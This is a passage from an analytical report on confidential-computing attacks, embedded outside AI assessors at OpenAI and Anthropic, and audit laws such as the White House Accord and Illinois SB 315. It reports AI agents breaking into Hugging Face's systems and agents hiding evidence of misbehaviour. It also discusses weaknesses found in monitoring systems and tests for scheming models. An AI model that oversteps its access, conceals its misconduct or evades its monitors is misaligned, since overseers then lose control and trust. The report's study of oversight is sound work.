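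The industry's own definition of confidential computing supports treating physical attacks as in scope. According to Bertani's *Confidential Computing*, the Confidential Computing Consortium, a trade body, wants attacks by a platform's "owner, operator, or exploiter" to be economically or logically unviable. An attack that costs €50 is hard to call economically unviable. Intel's technical documents exclude physical attacks, but its *Platform Security Report* for the same year advertises TDX and a related product as offering "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads" (Intel, 2026).

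The vendors can fairly answer that they disclosed the exclusion years earlier. They could add that far more administrators can log in remotely than people can open a server, so keeping the administrators out is worth a lot. The guide *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that customers trust the cloud company to host the hardware but not to operate the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. That distinction makes sense if the threat is a lone rogue employee, but much less sense if the company is acting under a court order, because the company controls both the building and the hypervisor.

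### Three buyers

The exclusion is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and trusts the company's guards and technicians. A TEE still protects the hospital's data against other customers, hackers who take over the host software, and remote administrators. *TEE Anchor* makes the same point about tightly guarded data centres. The hospital should still ensure its software accepts only processors in the cloud company's data centres, since a stolen key could otherwise let a server elsewhere pose as one of them.

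A law firm that rents cheap AI chips from a company it barely knows is in a worse position. It wanted the TEE so that it wouldn't have to trust the operator, but the exclusion leaves it unprotected against that operator. The firm could ask for Intel's cryptographic integrity mode, which makes some tampering harder, but DDRop could forge the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine even in this mode. If a leak would be ruinous, the firm should find an operator it trusts or keep the documents on its own machines.

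Some networks let anyone join with any server that passes attestation, so users can't choose who operates the servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one node of Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential programs, and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. Secret Network's own assessment, in response to TEE.fail, was that no data or funds were at risk because it had already introduced defences after WireTap.

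The exclusion matters most for two states that want to use attestation to check an agreement on AI. Suppose each promises not to train models above a certain size, and servers in both countries attest to the software they run. The state under inspection controls the buildings and can order its technicians to tamper with the machines. With one stolen key, it could make servers that were training a forbidden model appear to be running permitted software. A state could also afford the more difficult attacks that the vendors exclude, such as opening the chip, so the low price of the equipment hardly matters here.

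Attestation alone would therefore be weak evidence of compliance. The inspecting state would also need its own list of processors, tamper-evident seals, cameras, and samples for the destructive tests that Brundage and colleagues recommend. With those controls, attestation could still save inspectors a great deal of work, since they could concentrate on the hardware without examining the software on every server by hand. The two states would also have to agree on a chip maker, which may be difficult if its master keys are in one of the two countries.

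### Stating the exclusion in an audit

*Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, a technical paper Intel first released in November 2025, is the most useful model for an audit's scope. It separates software attacks from physical ones and lists what Intel's memory protection covers (Intel, 2026).

| Protection against | Software attacks, both modes | Physical attacks, default mode | Physical attacks, cryptographic integrity mode |
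|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Altering data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Replaying old data | Yes | No | No |

Intel explains that "Partial" means confidentiality holds only against someone who sees the encrypted data once, for example after removing a memory module, and not against someone who watches it change. Although the paper came out after WireTap, neither mode in the table stops a physical attacker from replaying old data, the weakness that DDRop exploited.

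An assessor should also give the reason for each exclusion. In its review of Intel TDX 1.5, Google says it skipped one component because it was not ready and did not examine the source code of another because the code was unavailable. It also excluded attacks that reveal secrets through patterns of memory access, "despite the known risk".

For an AI service, the scope could say something like this (the details are invented):

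> We did not test physical attacks, and the chip maker does not claim to prevent them. Our conclusion that staff cannot read prompts assumes that nobody has tampered with the servers' memory or stolen an attestation key. The app accepts only the processors listed in Appendix B. We did not inspect the buildings where they are kept.

The summary should also state the assumption about attackers next to the conclusion, because many people read nothing else. It should list the attacks that were attempted as well as the attackers that were assumed. In the WhatsApp audit, Trail of Bits assumed insiders with physical access to the servers but attempted no physical attacks, and a hurried reader could mistake the assumption for a test. The scope should also list which processors the client's software accepts. Otherwise, a careful inspection of one data centre provides little evidence about whether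 users actually reach it.

### Changes by autumn 2026

The hardware had changed little a year after the first attacks. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Intel recommends the cryptographic integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but lists it only for fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 chips, not for the third-generation chips that Battering RAM affected. The mode also takes up memory space otherwise used for error correction, so operators have a reason to leave it off.

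Intel also plans to drop SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids processors and focus on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel did not cite security as a reason. The company promises better attestation for TDX but has given no date.

AMD has become somewhat more willing to fix flaws outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) disclosed a physical attack on the security processor inside its chips. AMD called the attack out of scope but fixed it anyway, with updates it had begun releasing in November 2025. Vendors can evidently fix an excluded flaw when a firmware update is enough, so customers should ask for a fix even when the threat model doesn't entitle them to one. AMD also sells protection against physical attack in another market. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical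 Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* describes tamper-resistant versions of AMD's Versal chips, which are a separate line from its EPYC server processors.

The larger change has been in how services decide which machines to trust. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a protected virtual machine is running in a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* would have an organisation vouch for its machines. Intel suggests that owners use the certificates of individual machines to show which they control.

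These measures make a key stolen from a server outside an approved data centre much less useful. They don't protect users from the organisation that runs an approved data centre, and they make users more dependent on whoever maintains the list. Apple goes further for Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres by requiring the attestation of sensitive components to rest on at least two independent vendors. If that works as Apple describes, an iPhone would not accept a server on the basis of a forged Intel attestation alone.

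## Assessors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders with the right equipment can test a processor without its maker's permission, but they can't check from outside whether an AI developer's staff act on the alerts from a training run, or whether its safety tests would catch a deceptive model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting embedded assessors, who are outsiders working inside a developer's offices or systems for a period. Most study how models behave, and those who examine infrastructure look mainly at the monitoring systems. The value of their work depends on the same terms as an ordinary security audit, especially who picks the assessor and who decides what the public may read.

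### Two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of humans losing control of AI, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August. On July 28, METR had published an outline of the questions such an investigation should answer, the access it might need and how to share the results. Critics objected to calling the investigation independent because OpenAI could redact the report, refuse future access or stop providing free use of its models. That objection holds even if OpenAI made no threats, because investigators who want future access know that OpenAI could refuse it.

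The other review, of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, ran from July 21 to August 11. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. If both worked every weekday, they spent about 32 person-days, roughly a third of the time NCC Group spent on Google's private AI service.

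OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary became public on October 22, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed, although they said they expected more openness in future evaluations. The review found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The review covered the monitoring system only as it existed up to July 21, and OpenAI was expanding the system while the review was under way.

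Of the kinds of embedded work, this is the closest to a penetration test, and METR had done it before. In March METR described a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In October it argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI agents as security-critical infrastructure, because agents had started covering up evidence of misbehaviour.

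### How the companies chose their assessors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on September 12 for the industry to slow AI progress, starting with embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

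Neither company appears to have held an open call for assessors, and several of those they picked had already worked with them. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI before its release. OpenAI says that it has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and that some of this testing is open-ended, with the outside teams using their own methods.

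Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites experts who worry about independence because the companies choose their own reviewers. The companies could fairly reply that very few organisations have the skills, and that they need to trust the people they let in. The Kubernetes calls for proposals suggest that an open competition might have drawn much the same candidates. But Kubernetes published the losing bidders' scores. Without such a record, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic passed over a qualified group because it seemed likely to be more critical.

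In September Anthropic announced that it was working on a partnership with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended, according to Reuters. On October 15 Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside assessors.

First-tier assessors carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which also belongs to the consortium testing for CBRN threats for the European Commission, is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has published a pilot review of the previous one. Second-tier assessors receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. Third-tier assessors have similar publication rights and access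 comparable to an employee's. METR is the only assessor in this tier so far. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic set four requirements for assessors of its most advanced models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Assessors need the expertise to recognise when an evaluation has failed, financial and operational independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. The first tier does not meet the publication requirement. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider publication rights after the current review, so it may see that tier as a trial period.

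By the end of September, OpenAI had published its priorities and principles for third-party assessments. On November 16, it announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US president and the largest AI companies.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The last two depend heavily on the quality of OpenAI's monitoring. The questions seem to have come from Apollo, which had published a post on October 1 about four claims that every safety case (a structured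 argument that a system is safe enough) must make about such behaviour.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of what the model did, and the monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for another test of the monitoring systems. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.

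Unlike the other assessors at OpenAI, Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is closer to supplementation, which provides expertise the developer lacks, than to confirmation of the developer's claims. OpenAI may benefit a great deal from the work, but it probably has three independent assessors rather than four, because Goodfire's role is not independent assessment.

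### The terms side by side

Anthropic's terms for METR in the table come from the reports by Reuters and Infobae, and from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The terms at OpenAI come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from Apollo's statements, which Mowshowitz quotes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
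|---|---|---|
| Duration | Not reported | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six people | Apollo: six people. Transluce: number not given |
| Systems open | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, some of them unreleased, with selected test results and training records. Apollo also sees monitoring systems |
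| Systems closed | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for anything beyond the agreed list |
| Payment | METR takes none for risk assessments | Transluce takes none. OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Approval of individuals | Not reported | OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff |
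| Interviews | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may talk to pre-approved employees, and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information (Apollo); intellectual property and other non-public information (Transluce) |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: one report, without results on internal-only models |
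| Appeal | METR may say publicly that a redaction was unjustified | Transluce may go to OpenAI's executives and a board committee. Both assessors may say how redactions affected their conclusions |

METR's team at Anthropic can see what a risk researcher there would see, apart from listed exceptions, whereas assessors at OpenAI can see what the agreement lists and must ask for the rest. This difference matters most for unexpected problems, because an assessor can't request a document without knowing that it exists.

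Anthropic's exceptions could still keep important information from assessors. The company withholds model architecture because METR may also work for competitors, though Clubic reports that it generally tries to share this information, after internal approval, when the need is strong enough. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning internally and less in readable text, monitoring that relies on reading the text would catch less, and an assessor unaware of the design might overestimate how well the monitoring works. Reuters describes this as a key sticking point in the negotiations, since information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks.

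### Transluce's contract with OpenAI

Transluce published its terms on November 13, before the work began. It agreed to assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The tests apply to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They also see selected tests, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and they can use some of their own tools. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish each request, OpenAI's answer and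 the effect on Transluce's conclusions.

Transluce's promise to publish the requests that OpenAI refuses is one of the best terms in the arrangement. In its review for Google, NCC Group could not inspect crash behaviour directly, and readers know this only because the firm chose to mention it. OpenAI can still refuse Transluce's requests, but Transluce has committed in advance to making those refusals public.

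OpenAI must approve each embedded person and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want the first two checks before granting access. The conflict-of-interest check is more awkward, because a company could treat a researcher's past criticism as a conflict. Transluce does not say that it will disclose any rejections, though it could easily add them to what it reports.

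**Money.** Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing, supplies devices and provides a temporary workspace.

**Redaction.** Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public, so OpenAI could apply this category very broadly. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

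Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI has not released. Suppose its staff found that OpenAI's tests reliably caught deception in two released models but missed it in an internal one. The public report could describe the two successes but would have to omit the failure, so a reader might conclude that the tests work even though the assessors knew of an exception.

OpenAI has an understandable reason to keep unreleased products secret, but internal models are an important part of what embedded assessors were supposed to examine. At the end of September, Apollo Research argued that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A public report limited to released models leaves out much of that earlier stage.

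Transluce takes disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee receives the full, unredacted findings, including those on internal models, so at least some people with authority over the company will learn of failures that aren't made public. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governance and has more reason than an outside arbitrator to consider the company's interests. Apple's bounty has a similar weakness because Apple hears appeals against its own decisions.

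### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it on December 4, 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and a checklist. AEF-1 sets minimum working conditions for evaluators, whereas the assurance levels grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. If several assessors report against the same list, readers can compare their independence and access without having to interpret each contract.

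It does not show them whether the tests were any good. Transluce also founded and chairs the forum, so it will describe its own conditions with a checklist from a body it leads. That isn't a serious problem if the report gives the facts behind each answer, but a bare statement that the pilot complied with AEF-1 would be worth little.

The conflict-of-interest rules have drawn the sharpest criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under review, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. He also finds the rules lenient on family ties and friendships, and says an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

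He illustrates the gaps with an invented founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father, whom they had asked to invest in the company, funds the evaluator through his charity. During the evaluation the sister offers the founder a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up.

Most of these gaps are easy to close. The standard could require evaluators to disclose job offers and any work for the company in the past few years, much as Apple makes former employees wait 18 months before they can claim a bounty. Gaps involving donors are harder to close, because a foundation may not know everything its founder owns, or may not want to reveal it.

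Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that AEF-1 cannot address assessors' hope of future access. Transluce and OpenAI already intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while negotiating the second assessment. A disclosure form cannot remove the pressure this creates, but a contract guaranteeing the second assessment regardless of the first one's findings would reduce it considerably.

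### How far the access falls short

OpenAI's critics mainly compare the November agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo said in September that meaningful outside testing required access equivalent to an employee's, but accepted less in November.

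Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if the auditors have employee-level access, and that OpenAI was quietly abandoning an "awkward overpromise". The contracts support his factual claims, though he may well hold a grudge over being fired.

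Under Apollo's rules for interviews, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches it with a concern, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The attestation rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and a formal statement gives the public something to hold the company to. The approved list is harder to defend. An engineer who believes that managers ignored a warning will probably not raise it if the first step is to tell OpenAI. According to Reuters, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff the day before Anthropic announced its tiers.

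OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The agreements give assessors much more access than an outside tester gets through a public interface. Mowshowitz says they fall short of the pledge but is still glad that OpenAI signed them voluntarily.

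The reply about missing standards is only partly convincing. AEF-1 covers outside evaluations generally, and there is no agreed equivalent for embedded work, so OpenAI has to settle many details itself. But Anthropic gave METR much wider access a month earlier, when it faced the same lack of standards. The missing standards also don't explain why OpenAI delivered less than the employee-like access it had promised.

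Wide access may also be more than a small team can use. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would miss some important things. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of examined process. Another difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

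Apollo's six people may be enough to answer a defined question. If they work full time for four months, they will spend around 500 person-days, more than four times what NCC Group spent on WhatsApp's service. That is a respectable effort for testing four claims, though far too little to judge a whole company.

### The letter on independence and the question of money

On September 18, six days after the pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make embedded assessments credible. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations had signed the letter when it was published, and Transluce later reported more than 200 signatories.

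The letter says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Each company should embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its employees. The evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.

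OpenAI meets the condition about several organisations better than Anthropic, which has one assessor with deep access. Transluce published its terms early, which meets the letter's request for transparency. However, it does not have full editorial control because its contract bans it from publishing results about internal models. Anthropic's first tier falls further short because its assessor needs approval to publish and so has no final say over its own report.

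The letter's rules on payment are fairly mild. They forbid payment that depends on the result but allow an ordinary fee, which is how most security auditors are paid. The nonprofits have gone further. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free use of their models. The common complaint that AI companies pay their evaluators is therefore wrong about METR and Transluce's pilot.

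The complaint applies more strongly to the commercial firms. The letter's condition about other significant business could be difficult for a large consultancy such as Accenture to meet if it also sells services built on Anthropic's models. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that money would not easily sway Goodfire, but readers of its findings should still know that the company under assessment had wanted to buy it.

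Assessors that refuse fees need other funding. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Bak-Coleman argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and people who move between evaluators and companies. A donor with AI shares has less influence than a client who can withhold a fee, since the donor usually has no say over a particular report. But the donor's interest may not be as obvious to readers as the client's.

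Even a well-funded assessor needs the company's permission to work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and companies, with no uniform rules to correct it. A developer can replace an assessor more easily than an assessor can find another developer with comparable models, and changing who pays the assessor does not change that.

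### Confidentiality and the right to publish

In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more flexible. Its final terms for METR protect a reviewer's freedom to publish more strongly than any others in either programme. Anthropic cannot veto a report, can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and must let METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

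Anthropic says it keeps some control because some information about its safety work would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore offers assessors deep access in exchange for published evidence and reasoned conclusions. The Straits Times reports that AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic tries to prevent this with binding agreements and by separating METR's embedded team from their METR colleagues. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

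These worries are reasonable, because an assessor that holds secrets from several AI developers at once is an attractive target, and the developers can't fully control how well it protects itself. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

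Security justifies only some redactions. Publishing a method for evading a monitoring system is most dangerous before the company has fixed the weakness. Details of how a company trains its models may stay valuable to competitors for much longer. Neither security nor commercial secrecy justifies redacting a finding merely because it is embarrassing, and Apollo's agreement explicitly bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. An assessor could make unjustified redactions easier to detect by labelling each redaction with its reason and, for security redactions, a date on which the company must reconsider it.

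Even under the better terms, Anthropic redacted parts of an early November METR report on the company. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, in a deep-access investigation that began before the October announcement. It concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down. METR told readers that the company had removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

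Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, which they would not have learned under the terms of the summer review at OpenAI. They still can't check the reasoning themselves, so believing the conclusion depends largely on trusting METR, much as readers of Google's audit had to trust NCC Group's ratings. Another embedded assessor with the same access could examine the redacted material and say whether it agreed, which is one reason to embed several organisations at each company.

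### Reports since the agreements

METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since the tiers were created. The first, on October 20, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the second, on November 5, covered the risks from automated research.

The OpenAI agreements are too recent to have produced much. By November 23, a week after OpenAI announced them, METR had listed no report from its new work there. Transluce's six weeks run from early December into January 2027. If Apollo started as soon as the agreement was announced, its four months will end in mid-March. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the signing that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo's reports will have to cover access and resources, because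 it has agreed to list the questions it could not assess, but only OpenAI can show whether the findings changed what it did.

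## Rules and pledges that require an external auditor

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to invite their assessors and could stop doing so. By late 2026, six AI companies had pledged to President Trump to use outside auditors, Illinois had made yearly audits mandatory for the largest developers, and California had written rules for auditors. These measures mostly concern whether a company has controls and follows them. None requires a technical security audit like those by Trail of Bits and NCC Group.

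### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

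1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

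Banks and listed companies have long used similar arrangements. The concern about models breaking into other systems is more recent, and Mascellino links it to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but a commentary on Mondaq points out that it carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas, including independent evaluation.

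Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3 and set dates, according to a White House statement that CNA (2026) reported.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
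| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance with the Accord |

The deadlines are in an odd order, because an auditor who starts work in early January may find that the company has not yet adopted the standards its controls are supposed to meet. The auditor could still give useful advice on what is missing, but could hardly give an opinion on whether the controls meet the standards. The job has also changed slightly. The Accord calls for an outsider to assess whether the controls work, while the December statement refers to monitoring model safety, and a company could do one without the other.

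The Accord leaves the most important terms to the companies. According to Mondaq, it sets no auditor qualifications, independence test or audit methods, does not require publication, and gives the government no role in choosing or approving the auditor. Because the Accord accepts an "evaluator" in place of an auditor, a company could count the assessors it already has. OpenAI has linked its November agreements with assessors to the Accord, although none of them examines all of OpenAI's controls.

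Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She particularly warns about narrow scopes, because customers might take a favourable report on a few controls as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her firm would gain from the minimum qualifications she recommends. Her description of the gap is still accurate, and Mondaq's commentary reaches much the same conclusion.

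The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill some of the gaps. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The companies also have little reason to set demanding standards for their own auditors.

### Illinois: a yearly audit of the largest developers

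Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year.

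The duty applies to a "large frontier developer", as defined in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The company must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it and its affiliates must together have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the definition, whichever is later.

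The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires each large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how the developer handles catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders, but the Act sets no minimum level of protection. The duty to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident.

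To qualify, an auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. There is no licence or exam. Security expertise is not mentioned, although the auditor will have to judge a company's account of how it protects its model weights.

Independence means that neither the developer nor the auditor has a financial interest in the other and that the fee does not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit clause has no specific rule for auditors who previously advised the company or hope to work there later, but it requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them. It also has no rule against replacing an auditor whose last report was critical.

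The access rules are fairly strong. The auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require confidentiality and on-premises reading.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the internal controls in detail and explain the methods used. A named lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a high-level summary, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

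The company redacts the report itself. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and where possible it must describe and justify each removal. Officials can ask for the report, but this clause entitles them only to a redacted version. The law gives the auditor no express right to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, a right METR has under its voluntary agreement with Anthropic.

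Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues guess that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so the maximum fine for a first violation may be no more than the cost of such an audit. A company would probably worry more about damage to its reputation than about the fine.

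A developer could eventually satisfy Illinois's requirements by following federal rules instead. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, including independent audits and the reporting of serious incidents. The White House Accord would not qualify because it has no reporting requirement. The FRONTIER Act might qualify if Congress passes a strong enough version.

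### California: rules for auditors but no duty to be audited

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditors on September 9, 2026, but neither requires any developer to have an audit. The state's existing frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups that law with others that rely on companies to assess themselves and disclose the results.

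SB 813 allows the state to recognise auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the application requirements and criteria by January 1, 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The organisation may charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on its findings. It reports to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to include its audit results.

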